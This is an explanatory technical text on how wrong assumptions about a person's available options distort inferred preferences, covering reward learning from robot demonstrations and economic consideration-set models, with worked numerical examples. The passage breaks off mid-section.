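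Freedman and colleagues simulated learning when the learner assumes the wrong choice set. They used demonstrations because the grounding function maps each demonstrated path to itself, so it cannot be another source of error.

### Five ways to be wrong about the options

The classification starts from the best option, the one with the highest true reward across both sets. The letter A means that this option is in both the set the person chose from and the set the learner assumes. The letter B means that it is only in the learner's assumed set. A number then describes how the two sets overlap.

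| | 1: assumed set is smaller, and all of it is real | 2: assumed set contains all the real options and more | 3: each set contains options that the other lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: best option is in both sets** | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| **B: best option is only in the assumed set** | Cannot occur | B2 | B3 |

B1 cannot occur. It requires the best option to be one that the learner assumes but the person doesn't have, and in column 1 the person has every option the learner assumes.

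In A1, the person can take more paths than the learner thinks, but the best path is obvious to both. In A2, the learner assumes the person can take extra paths, all of them worse than the best real one. In B2, one of the extra paths is better than anything the person could do, such as a shortcut they didn't know about. In B3, the learner makes the same error as in B2 and also leaves out some of the person's real options.

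The letter depends on what the person wants, which the learner is trying to find out. The shopper who notices only the flashy packet of peanuts is an A2 case if they like flashy packaging and a B2 case if they prefer value. A designer can influence the number by making the assumed set larger or smaller, but cannot know the letter in advance.

### Choices that should be impossible

The table has no row for the case where the best option is available to the person but missing from the learner's assumed set. Freedman and colleagues leave it out because the learner would detect that its assumed set is wrong. Someone who always picks the best option would pick this one, so the learner would observe a path that it had assumed the person could not take. The learner should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. Freedman and colleagues leave out every other case in which the person's choice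 lies outside the assumed set for the same reason.

This argument holds only if the person chooses perfectly. If the person has two options worth 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, they take the worse option 27% of the time. When the assumed set contains only that option, such a demonstration gives no sign that the set is wrong. More demonstrations help, because the chance that five independent ones all miss the better option is about 0.1%.

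Researchers also differ on what a learner should do when a person makes a choice it assumed was impossible. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify exactly when a wrong model of the person still leads to the right reward function, given unlimited data. Their definition requires that the learner never see data its model rules out, because algorithms may handle such data differently. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, add the path the learner had ruled out to its assumed choice set.

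A learner can also look for choices that are possible but hard to explain. The robot in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates $\beta$ together with the reward. In one example, the demonstrator keeps a cup away from a person's body, a preference that none of the robot's candidate reward functions can express. The robot's belief spreads over all the candidates, mostly at low values of $\beta$, which in effect treats the demonstration as noise.

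That check would not have caught the errors in the grid experiments, because every path was optimal under at least one candidate reward function. A learner that assumes the wrong choice set can arrive at a false explanation that fits the demonstration well.

### The experiment

The four grids have 20 by 20 squares. Each square contains between 0 and 1 unit of lava, and the goal is in the bottom right corner. The robot starts at the top left, moves one square at a time in any of eight directions, and stops when it reaches the goal or after 35 steps. The quickest route takes 19 diagonal moves, which leaves room for detours. The reward of a path adds up three features:

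$$r(\xi) = w_{\text{lava}} \cdot (\text{lava encountered}) + w_{\text{goal}} \cdot (\text{goal reached}) + w_{\text{alive}} \cdot (\text{number of steps})$$

The learner knows that $w_{\text{goal}}$ is 2 and must infer the other two weights, starting from a uniform belief. A negative $w_{\text{alive}}$ means the person wants the robot to hurry, and a positive one means they prefer long paths.

For each grid, the researchers collected every path that is optimal under at least one candidate reward function. They then drew random pairs of sets from these paths, using one set as the actual choice set and the other as the assumed one. They drew six pairs for each class in each grid, or 24 pairs per class.

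In every run, a simulated person picked the best path in the actual set. The learner then updated its belief twice by the Boltzmann rule, once with the actual set and once with the assumed set. For each of the two beliefs, the researchers computed the path that a robot would take if it maximised the average reward function under that belief, and they scored both paths by the true reward:

$$\text{regret} = r_{\text{true}}(\text{path from the correct set}) - r_{\text{true}}(\text{path from the assumed set})$$

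Regret is thus measured against a learner that knows the choice set, not one that knows the true reward. A single demonstration leaves even this learner unsure of the weights, so it may plan a mediocre path. A learner that assumes the wrong set sometimes gets closer to the true weights by luck and plans a better path, which makes its regret negative.

The second measure was the entropy of the learner's belief under the correct choice set minus its entropy under the wrongly assumed set. A positive value means the error made the learner overconfident, and a negative value means it made the learner underconfident.

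### What the errors cost

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Typical effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | Too confident |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | Not confident enough |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | Too confident |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | Not confident enough |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | No clear tendency |

The median regret was 0 in every class. A wrong choice set usually changed the learner's belief, but not by enough to change which path looked best. The averages therefore depend on a minority of runs, and in B3 on very few. The highest regret in B3 was 24.7, about fifteen times the highest in B2 (1.64). That run accounts for half of the B3 average, which would be about 1.1 without it. Given the standard deviation, at least one other B3 run must have had a regret above 10.

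With 24 runs per class, these averages are imprecise. The B2 mean has a standard error of about 0.13 and is less than two standard errors above zero, as is the B3 mean. B3 is worrying because of the mechanism behind its worst runs, which doesn't depend on the sample size.

In the experiment, A2 learners were less sure of their conclusions than they should have been, by 0.256 on average, and A1 learners were too sure by the same amount. This looks odd at first, because a learner that assumes more options believes that the person rejected more of them, and one would expect that to make it surer.

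A likely explanation is that added options can shift the learner's belief in different directions. Suppose someone demonstrates a path with 1 unit of lava, and the learner starts with even odds that a unit of lava is worth −1 or +1 to that person. If the learner assumes the only alternative had 2 units, it becomes 73% confident that the person dislikes lava (with $\beta = 1$). If it assumes there was also a path without lava, the person seems to have passed over both more and less lava, and the learner's confidence returns to 50%. These effects cancel only if the learner allows for mistakes. Jonnavittula and Losey find that larger assumed sets make a learner more confident if it assumes people are perfectly rational.

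### People who stop at the goal

Random sets don't show how such an error would arise in practice, so Freedman and colleagues added a fifth grid with a more natural error. People may take "goal" to mean the place where a path ends, and so consider only paths that end there. The learner treats the goal as one of three features and assumes that the person considered every path that is optimal under some candidate reward function, including one that avoids the lava altogether but does not end at the goal.

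The simulated person never considers the lava-free path and demonstrates a long one that crosses lava and ends at the goal. The learner assumes that the person considered the lava-free path and rejected it. The learner's resulting belief was badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666, roughly three times the B2 average. It was also underconfident, with an entropy change of −0.614.

The two sets differed in a single path, and the error is easy to imagine in a real project, where the engineer and the user can mean different things by the same word. But the experiment used only one grid and one simulated person, and the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people think of goals this way.

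### How the learner comes to believe the opposite

The worst case arises when the person has only bad options. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the true reward function penalises both lava and time. The person has two poor paths available and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava.

A B2 learner assumes a set with both of these paths and a few others, some of which are shorter than the demonstrated path and cross the same amount of lava. Because the person passed over a path with more lava, the learner correctly infers that they dislike lava. But it also assumes that they passed over shorter paths, so it wrongly infers that they prefer longer ones.

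A B3 learner's set lacks the path with more lava. It contains only the demonstrated path and several that are shorter or cross less lava. The demonstrated path is the longest in this set and crosses the most lava, so the learner infers that the person wants to maximize both length and lava, the opposite of what they actually want.

A made-up example puts numbers on this. A person dislikes both lava and delay, and has two paths:

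- path P, with 2 units of lava and 2 of delay
- path Q, with 3 units of lava and 2 of delay

They demonstrate P. The learner uses $\beta = 1$ and considers four equally likely reward functions, in which a unit of lava and a unit of delay are each worth +1 or −1.

| Options that the learner assumes | Belief that the person dislikes lava | Belief that they dislike delay | Belief that they like both |
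|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (correct) | 73% | 50% | 13% |
| P, Q, and a path with 2 lava and 1 delay (B2) | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| P, a path with 2 lava and 1 delay, and a path with 1 lava and 2 delay (B3) | 33% | 33% | 47% |

With the correct set, the demonstration gives no information about delay, because P and Q take equally long. In the B3 row, the opposite of the true reward function is the most probable of the four, and the probability of the true one has fallen to 13%. If the person demonstrates the same path five times under the same conditions, the odds in favour of the opposite rise to about 700 to 1. The study used one demonstration per run, so its regrets do not include the effect of repeated demonstrations.

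The reversal is complete only if the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. This cannot happen in the A classes, because the person picks the best option of all. In B2 the assumed set contains everything the person could do. If they had at least two options of different value, the set includes a rejected option that is worse than their choice, and comparing the two still gives the learner correct evidence about which is better. In B3 the learner may have left out every worse option.

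A person with only one option is the exception, because they reject nothing. The value-minded peanut shopper is an example. This is a B2 case, but the learner still concludes the opposite of the truth.

### When the errors cancel out

Mean regret in the A classes was close to zero, and Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it is exactly zero in expectation. Suppose the person would make the same choice $c$ from either of two sets, $X$ and $Y$. Let $R(X, c)$ be the true reward the robot earns if the learner interprets $c$ as a choice from $X$ and acts on its conclusion.

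If $X$ is the actual set and the learner assumes $Y$, the regret is

$$\text{Regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c)$$

If the roles are swapped, so that $Y$ is the actual set and the learner assumes $X$, the regret is

$$\text{Regret}(Y, X) = R(Y, c) - R(X, c) = -\text{Regret}(X, Y)$$

If the robot earns a reward of 5 after interpreting the choice with $X$ and 4 after interpreting it with $Y$, then it loses 1 of reward by mistaking $X$ for $Y$ and gains 1 by mistaking $Y$ for $X$. If each pair of sets is equally likely to come up in either order, these losses and gains cancel, and the average change is zero. The same is true of any measure that changes sign when the sets are swapped, including the change in entropy.

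Swapping the sets turns every A1 case into an A2 case, so their results mirror each other. The means are 0.04 and −0.04, and the standard deviations are identical. Two independent random samples would not agree so closely, so the researchers probably used the same pairs in both orders. If so, the −0.04 for A2 is the A1 result with its sign changed, not separate evidence that assuming too many options helps. It is also less than half its standard error of about 0.1. The theorem also covers A3, because the best option is in both sets and swapping them gives another A3 case. The measured mean of −0.001 is consistent with the theorem.

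The requirement that the person choose the same option from either set fails in the B classes. If the learner assumes a shortcut that the person doesn't have, swapping the sets gives the shortcut to the person and removes it from the learner's assumed set. The person would use the shortcut, and the learner would observe a choice it assumed was impossible, so there is no unnoticed gain to offset the unnoticed loss in the original case. People who make mistakes break the requirement even in the A classes, since adding options to a set changes how often they pick each one.

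The other condition, that errors in both directions are equally likely, is hard to defend for any particular system, because designers don't pick choice sets at random. A designer who assumes people can choose any feasible path always errs towards too many options. The theorem gives no guarantee in that case, because the matching gains occur when designers assume too few options.

In other parts of the learner's model, too, one error can do more harm than its opposite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan on whether people simply perform a task or adapt their behaviour to teach the learner. A learner that wrongly expects to be taught always does worse than one that wrongly expects people to simply perform the task.

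Based on their results, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. A large set protects against leaving out the real options that prevent a reversal. But each added path may also be better than anything the person could really do, which would turn an A case into B2. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar trade-off for feedback in general, in which a larger set makes each choice more informative but may increase bias if the options don't match what the person had in mind. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the opposite, assuming too few options.

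### How large an error is too large

The five classes sort errors by which options the learner gets wrong but not by how much, so a B2 error may involve an imagined path that is slightly better or vastly better. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a learner's model of people has to be. In their first theorem, which covers tasks with continuous actions, they construct people who can be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function. These people deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

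Their other main result assumes a form of smoothness. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause them to switch to vanilla. The error in the reward is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{\kappa} \, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the true reward weights, $\tilde{\theta}$ the inferred ones and $\kappa$ the strength of the smoothness. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Simulations in grid worlds and a lunar-landing game agreed with this more hopeful result, as did a test with demonstrations by real people.

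The bound can be applied to choice sets. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule and the learner assumes all of their real options plus some imagined ones, the divergence for a single choice works out as

$$D = \ln \frac{\sum_{c \in C_{\text{assumed}}} e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c \in C_{\text{actual}}} e^{\beta r(c)}}$$

Suppose the person has two options worth 0 each and $\beta = 1$. If the learner imagines a third option worth −3, $D$ is 0.02. If the imagined option is worth +3, $D$ is 2.4, about a hundred times as large. Imagining an option the person doesn't have is therefore almost harmless if the option is bad but not if it is good, which fits the low regret in A2 and the higher regret in B2. If the learner leaves out a real option, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

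A small $D$ limits only the error in the weights. Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments a slight error in the reward function leads to very different behaviour.

### Demonstrators with limited controls

The grid experiments leave out most of what makes real demonstrations difficult. The simulated people never made a mistake, the choice sets were mostly random, and the learner had only two unknown weights to infer. Freedman and colleagues proposed testing realistic biases and more complex environments next. Later studies have looked at specific reasons people's options are narrower than a learner assumes, but they don't sort the resulting errors into the five classes.

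A learner can assume the wrong options when the demonstrator's controls allow only some of the robot's movements. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*. In their grid, the demonstrator can move up, down, left and right, and reaches the opposite corner by following the top row and then the right-hand column. The robot can also move diagonally, but all the standard methods they tried kept to the demonstrated route.

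Their own method scores each state by how soon the demonstrator reached the goal from it. It ignores the demonstrator's actions and does not estimate the choice set. When the robot strays from the demonstrated path and later reaches a state it can score with confidence, the method fills in values for the states in between. The robot can then discover shortcuts, such as the diagonal it found in the grid.

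In a simulated maze, demonstrators could use only a tenth of the robot's maximum acceleration. The new method reached the goal every time, while a robot that directly copied the demonstrations reached it 12% of the time. On a real robot arm, where people used a joystick that moved one axis at a time, the new method completed a task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for the copying robot.

The method achieves this by assuming that the demonstrator wanted to reach the goal and that only progress towards it matters. A demonstrator might take a path around the edge of a grid because they cannot move diagonally, or because they want to keep the robot out of the middle. The method always assumes the first explanation, so if there is lava in the centre, the robot's shortcut could lead through it.

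### Openings that people overlook

People may also fail to notice an option they have. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) built mazes from solid blocks of 3 by 3 squares. Some blocks have openings in a slightly lighter colour, and each maze has a pink goal and a yellow goal. A demonstrator who overlooks the openings treats every block as a wall, so their actual choice set excludes paths through the openings.

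Four simulated demonstrators each walked through three mazes. They differed in whether they noticed the openings and whether they preferred pink or yellow. The difficult case is the demonstrator who prefers pink and overlooks the openings. In one maze, they can reach the pink goal anyway and go there. In the other two, it appears walled in, so they settle for yellow. A standard learner assumed that they knew about the openings and confidently concluded that they preferred yellow.

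The researchers' alternative infers the reward function and the demonstrator's view of the maze together. In terms of choice sets, the learner no longer assumes one set $C$ but keeps a belief about which set is the actual one:

$$P(r, C \mid c^*) \propto P(c^* \mid r, C) \, P(r, C)$$

Suppose that people go to their preferred goal 90% of the time if they believe they can reach both, and that the four combinations of preference and awareness are equally likely at first. The learner sees one visit to pink and two to yellow.

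| Demonstrator | Probability of these three visits |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices openings | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers pink, overlooks them | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, notices openings | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks them | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

A learner that assumes the demonstrator notices the openings compares only the two rows where this is true, and assigns 90% probability to the demonstrator preferring yellow. A learner that considers all four rows assigns 83% probability to the demonstrator preferring pink. The visits to yellow are only weak evidence against pink, because a demonstrator who overlooks the openings would see nowhere else to go.

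In the simulation, the learner that inferred both the demonstrator's preference and their awareness of the openings got the difficult case right and did about as well as the standard learner in the others. Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each demonstrator preferred and whether they had realised they could walk through the openings. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of participants judged the preference correctly. In the difficult one, 70% did, well above chance. The instructions had told participants that the openings were hard to see and that some demonstrators might not be paying attention to them, so the result shows that people can reason about overlooked options when prompted, but does not show whether they would do so unprompted.

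The learner had similar help, because the researchers specified in advance that it had to infer only whether the demonstrator noticed the openings. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless features a person might miss, and that a simple hard-coded model like theirs would not be enough.

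## Shoppers who do not consider every product

Economists face the problem of overlooked options when they study real buyers. A shop's records list what people bought but not what else they noticed, and in the usual economic model, buyers weigh everything on sale. The products a buyer actually weighs are called the consideration set, which is the economists' name for the actual choice set. Unlike the maze researchers, economists usually can't specify in advance what people might have missed, so they have looked for ways to estimate attention from data.

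### A purchase in two stages

In 1977 the economist Charles Manski proposed a model with two stages. The buyer arrives at a consideration set, by whatever process, and then chooses from it. Because the researcher doesn't see the set, the probability of buying product $j$ is a sum over every set that contains it:

$$P(j) = \sum_{C \ni j} P(C) \cdot \frac{e^{\beta r(j)}}{\sum_{k \in C} e^{\beta r(k)}}$$

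Here $P(C)$ is the probability that the buyer considers exactly the products in $C$, and the fraction is the Boltzmann rule. With ten products, each one belongs to 512 possible sets, and every further product doubles the number. Many models therefore assume that a buyer notices each product $k$ independently, with probability $\phi_k$:

$$P(C) = \prod_{k \in C} \phi_k \prod_{k \notin C} (1 - \phi_k)$$

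Even with the right model, purchases may not reveal which of the two packets of peanuts a shopper prefers. Suppose a shopper prefers value, always sees the flashy packet, and notices the dull one 37% of the time. With a reward of 1 for the preferred packet, 0 for the other, and $\beta = 1$, this shopper buys the flashy packet with probability $0.63 + 0.37 \times 0.27$, or 73%. A shopper who likes flashy packaging and always notices both packets also buys the flashy one 73% of the time. If nothing in the shop changes, we can't tell the two shoppers apart, however many purchases we observe. Xing's proof about votes on chatbot answers describes the same difficulty.

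Researchers need more information to separate attention from taste. They can ask buyers what they considered, but people misremember, as Guevara (2026) notes in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*. Eye-tracking records what people looked at, which only suggests what they considered. Researchers can also look for something that affects attention but not taste.

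### Computers that buyers had not heard of

Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used advertising for this purpose. Her data covered 723 computer models sold to American homes between 1996 and 1998, and a survey of households' media habits and computer purchases. She assumed that a buyer's chance of knowing about a computer depended on how heavily firms advertised it in each medium, how much similar buyers used that medium, and how long the computer had been on sale. There were far too many possible consideration sets to sum over, so she simulated one for each buyer.

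The assumption about attention had a large effect on the estimates. When every shopper was assumed to know about every computer, the estimated drop in sales from a 1% price rise on one line of Compaq Presario computers was 29.5%. Allowing for limited awareness reduced it to 3.5%. Firms can charge more when buyers are less sensitive to price, so the estimated median markup, the share of the price above production cost, rose from 5% to 15%.

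Goeree explains the direction of the change with an example of three identical computers, each known to a different third of the buyers. Every buyer chooses the only computer they know, so each seller has a monopoly. In a model that assumes full awareness, random variation in taste has to explain why similar people choose different computers when the computers are identical. The model then predicts that a small price rise would send many of a seller's buyers to a rival, although those buyers have never heard of one.

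However, nobody observed which computers people knew about, so the 15% depends on the assumption that advertising only informs people, when it may also make a product more attractive. Goeree tried a version in which advertising affected taste instead, and it fitted the firms' advertising decisions less well. But a strict statistical test rejected her own model too, though tests of this kind tend to reject any simplified model in large samples.

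### Price changes as evidence of attention

The method in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) does not require researchers to decide in advance what affects attention and what affects taste. For example, if people who already have an insurance plan compare all plans every year, raising the price of their current plan by $100 should have the same effect on switching as cutting the price of every rival by $100. If they look at other plans only when their own gets worse, they will respond to the first change but may not notice the second.

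In the simplest version of their model, customers are either asleep, and keep their current plan (plan 0), or awake, and compare all plans. The probability $\mu$ of being awake depends on the current plan's price $p_0$. Let $s_j^*$ be the share of awake customers who choose plan $j$. The observed shares are then

$$s_j = \mu(p_0)\, s_j^*, \qquad s_0 = 1 - \mu(p_0) + \mu(p_0)\, s_0^*$$

Standard choice models imply a symmetry among awake customers. A dollar on plan 0 drives as many of them to plan $j$ as a dollar on plan $j$ drives to plan 0. When one observed response is subtracted from the other, these equal effects cancel, and the remainder is due to attention:

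$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j} = \frac{1}{\mu} \frac{d\mu}{dp_0} \, s_j$$

Suppose plan $j$ has 10% of the market. A $10 rise in the price of plan 0 moves 3% of all customers to $j$, while a $10 rise in the price of $j$ moves 1% to plan 0. The difference of 2 percentage points, divided by $j$'s 10% share, is 0.2, so the rise in plan 0's price increased the number of customers who considered other plans by about a fifth.

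This gives the change in attention but not its level. To find the level, researchers need a further assumption, such as that everybody would pay attention if the price became high enough. The method also can't detect inattention that doesn't depend on price or any other measured feature of the products, as with the peanut shopper who notices the dull packet 37% of the time whatever it costs. And researchers could mistake a difference in taste for inattention if people resent a price rise on their own plan more than they value an equal saving elsewhere.

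Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related version, in which buyers notice each product independently, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices among random selections from ten bookstore products at random prices, and received the product they chose in one of them. The researchers knew the choice sets because they had generated them, making expensive products more likely to appear.

A model that used the true sets gave a price coefficient of −0.173, so raising a product's price by $10 divides the odds of choosing it by 5.6. A model that assumed all ten products were always available gave −0.054, which divides the odds by only 1.7. Because people often bought expensive products, this model's estimate implied that they hardly minded the price. The attention model, which also received no information about the sets, gave −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the fitting method. This is good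 evidence that the method can separate real tastes from availability, but weaker evidence about real inattention, because the computer picked the products by the same formula that the model assumed.

Ignoring attention made the students look less sensitive to price than they were, whereas it made the computer buyers in Goeree's study look more sensitive. Correcting an estimate therefore requires knowing which options people overlook, not just that they overlook some.

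The researchers then studied 79,286 people with prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the American public health programme for older people. They had about twelve plans to choose from on average, and 93.7% kept their plan from the year before. The table compares a model that assumes everyone considered every plan with one that allows for inattention.

| Estimate | Full attention | Limited attention |
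|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting used to a new plan | $1,224 | $287 |
| Effect of $100 more in annual premium on a plan's appeal | −0.43 | −0.63 |
| Effect of more variable costs on a plan's appeal | +0.16 | −0.17 |

The full-attention model can explain why so few people switched only if the cost of switching was very high. In the second model, an estimated 15% of people considered any plan besides their own. The last row shows the kind of reversal that Freedman and colleagues warned about, since people appear to like financial risk in the full-attention model but to dislike it in the second.

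The difference matters for a proposal to move people automatically into cheaper plans and let them move back. If switching really cost $1,224, most people would move back. In simulations with the second model, moving everyone brought almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 brought large benefits. No government had tried the policy, and the estimates could not be checked against known choice sets, as is possible in the laboratory.

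Other economists assume less and accept a range of answers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) assumes only a minimum number of options in each household's choice set and allows any relationship between attention and taste. It applies this method to households' choices of car insurance deductibles and finds that more than three in four households' choices can be explained only if their choice sets were limited.

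### Learning from part of the menu

Researchers can sometimes learn people's tastes without using the whole choice set. Daniel McFadden showed this in 1978 for people choosing where to live. He assumed that researchers knew all the available homes but had too many to compute with. In his method, the researcher keeps the chosen home, adds a few others, and analyses the choice as if these had been the only options.

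Let $C$ be the actual choice set and $D$ the smaller set that the researcher draws from it. Write $q(D \mid i)$ for the probability of drawing $D$ when the person chose option $i$. The probability that the person chooses $i$ and the researcher then draws $D$ is

$$P(i \mid C)\, q(D \mid i) = \frac{e^{\beta r(i)}}{\sum_{k \in C} e^{\beta r(k)}} \, q(D \mid i)$$

To find the probability that $i$ was the choice, given that the researcher drew $D$, divide by the sum of the same expression over all members of $D$. The sum over $C$ appears in every term, so it cancels:

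$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{e^{\beta r(i)}\, q(D \mid i)}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{\beta r(j)}\, q(D \mid j)}$$

If $q(D \mid j)$ is the same for every member of $D$, it cancels as well. This leaves the Boltzmann rule with $D$ in place of $C$, so with enough data the researcher estimates the same tastes as from the full set. For example, with ten options, the researcher might keep the chosen one and add two of the other nine at random. There are 36 possible pairs, so each set of three has probability 1/36 whichever of its members the person chose.

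Drawing some options more often than others distorts the result. Suppose people like A, B and C equally, and the researcher pairs each person's choice with A, or with B or C at random if the person chose A. A choice of B always produces the set {A, B}, but a choice of A produces it only half the time. Among people with that set, B is therefore chosen twice as often as A, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that people prefer B. Adding $\ln q(D \mid j)$ to each option's $\beta r(j)$ corrects the error.

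Even when every option is equally likely to be drawn, a small sample of a huge set can be uninformative. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives in multinomial logit and mixed multinomial logit models* (2021) notes that random draws from such a set are mostly irrelevant options, so researchers need a very large sample. This may partly explain why the robot-arm learner's conclusions varied so much when it compared a demonstration with only ten random trajectories. The cancellation also depends on the Boltzmann rule, so it can fail when some options are near-duplicates.

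Adding options that the buyer never had, by contrast, increases the denominator by an amount that depends on the tastes the researcher is trying to estimate, so the added weight doesn't cancel.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, simulated 1,000 people who each chose ten times from up to five options. When 30% of them lacked one random option and the model assumed that they had all five, the estimated weight on the options' measured attribute was 26% too low. When that 30% had only two options, it was 57% too low. They seemed to care less about the attribute because the model treated them as passing over better options that they did not have. As in the grid worlds, the error was larger when the wrongly added options were more appealing.

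### Past purchases as a substitute for the menu

McFadden's result is useful only if the researcher can find options that were definitely in the buyer's set. Crawford and colleagues suggested past purchases, because somebody who bought a chocolate bar last month must know it exists. They originally stated that any subset of the buyer's true options would work. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, pointed out that this leaves out McFadden's condition on how the subset arises. Crawford and colleagues agreed and published a correction the same year.

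A made-up example shows why the condition matters. Everybody chooses between products 1 and 2, and picks product 1 nine times out of ten. After two purchases, 82% of people have bought the same product twice. If a researcher uses purchase histories as choice sets, these people have only one option, so their purchases give no information about which product they prefer. The other 18% have bought each product once. If the researcher treats both of their purchases as choices from {1, 2}, product 1 is chosen half the time, and the products look equally popular.

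This is a mistake because buying product 1 twice would never have produced the set {1, 2}. The corrected method compares the sequence "1, then 2" only with "2, then 1", which would have produced the same set. If nothing changed between the purchases, both sequences are equally likely, so the researcher correctly learns nothing from the order. If product 2 was on sale the second time, the order is informative.

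More purchases also reduce the error. Guevara proved in 2026 that the error disappears as the purchase history grows, provided that the buyer's tastes, the choice set, and features such as prices stay the same. His simulations suggest that five past choices may be enough, but that cannot hold in general. In the example above, even ten purchases would give estimated odds of about 5.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Including older purchases lengthens the history, but prices or tastes are more likely to have been different when they were made.

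For chocolate bars bought outside the home, Crawford and colleagues estimated an average price coefficient of −1.74 when they assumed that every buyer considered the full range. The estimate was −0.78 with the corrected sets from past purchases and −0.60 with sets based only on the last year's purchases. As with the computers, assuming full attention made people look more sensitive to price. Nobody knows which bars these buyers considered, so the study shows how much the assumption matters but not which estimate is right.

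### Real alternatives missing from a survey

Leaving out real options can be harmful even when the researcher wrote the list. Surveys often describe imaginary products and let people answer that they would buy none of them. Someone who turns down a $20 trip to a beach may love beaches but live near a free one. In that case, McFadden's result doesn't apply, because the option they chose, the free beach, isn't in the survey.

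*The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference surveys* proposes a model that includes such substitutes. The researcher needs to know which real alternatives exist, but not which one a person likes best. In the paper's application, ignoring these alternatives noticeably biased the estimates of how much people would benefit.

### When the options follow the buyer's tastes

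Most of these methods assume that people with unusual tastes don't systematically receive unusual options. Recommender systems violate this assumption because they pick options to suit each buyer. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) call the resulting error "choice set confounding". It can arise even when the learner knows exactly which options each buyer saw.

Suppose that 200 of a streaming service's 1,000 users are horror fans. Given a choice between a horror film and a comedy, 90% of the fans and 10% of the others would pick the horror film, or 26% of all users. The recommender shows this pair to 90% of the fans but only 10% of the others, so 180 fans and 80 other users see it. Of these 260 people, 170 pick the horror film. A learner that ignores how the recommender chose who saw the pair concludes that 65% of users prefer horror.

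Confounding can also make an irrelevant option seem to influence people. In an example by Tomlinson and colleagues, some people prefer cats and others prefer dogs, and nobody's choice between the two depends on whether fish are available. But if cat people see fish among their options more often than dog people do, cats will be chosen more often when fish are available. Someone using a model designed to detect such influences would conclude that fish make cats more attractive. The researchers show that ordinary choosers with different tastes can produce any pattern of choices if they are matched to suitable option sets, so the pattern alone can't establish that one option changed how people saw another.

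They found evidence of confounding in two surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work and to the shops. Each respondent's choice set was the means of transport available to them. No recommender was involved, but people influence their own options. Someone who likes driving is more likely to own a car, so the same taste can both add driving to their choice set and lead them to choose it.

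A standard correction from causal inference weights each choice by one divided by the probability that such a person would see that set of options, so people who were unlikely to get the options they saw count more. In the streaming example, a fan's choice counts 1/0.9 times and another user's choice counts 10 times. The 162 fans and 8 other users who picked horror then count as 180 and 80, which gives 260 out of 1,000, the correct 26%.

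The correction requires a record of the information the recommender used to distinguish fans from other users, and each group must have had some chance of seeing the pair. If the service never shows horror films to people it classifies as comedy lovers, their choices contain no evidence about horror to reweight. The service would have to show horror films to some of them at random to learn whether they like horror.

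## A robot arm taught by people who cannot show what they want

A person teaching a robot may want a result they cannot demonstrate. Jonnavittula and Losey describe someone using a joystick to make an assistive robot arm carry a cup of coffee upright. Keeping the cup level requires coordinating all of the arm's many joints. An expert can do it, but this person spills at least 75% of the coffee however hard they try. They demonstrate their best attempt and hope the robot will account for their limits.

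The learner in this example considers two equally likely explanations, that the person wants the cup upright or that they want to spill coffee. With made-up numbers, the reward is minus the share of coffee spilled in the first case and plus that share in the second, and $\beta = 5$. The person demonstrates a path that spills 75% of the coffee.

| Options that the learner assumes | Belief that the person wants the cup upright |
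|---|---|
| Spilling 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% |
| Spilling 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% |

The demonstrated path spills more coffee than most of the options in the second row, so it looks like the choice of someone who enjoys spilling coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey note that the learner favors this explanation at any $\beta$ above zero.

Li and colleagues' method for demonstrators with limited controls would not help here. It rewards only progress towards the goal, so a tilted cup close to the table would score well.

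### Which way to err

Jonnavittula and Losey expect that a robot will always be somewhat wrong about what its user can do, so they ask whether it should assume too many options or too few. They analyse an idealised case in which the person always picks the best option they have and no two paths have the same reward. The robot's assumed choice set always includes the demonstrated path.

Under these conditions, a demonstration rules out every reward function except those that rank the demonstrated path above every other option in the assumed choice set.

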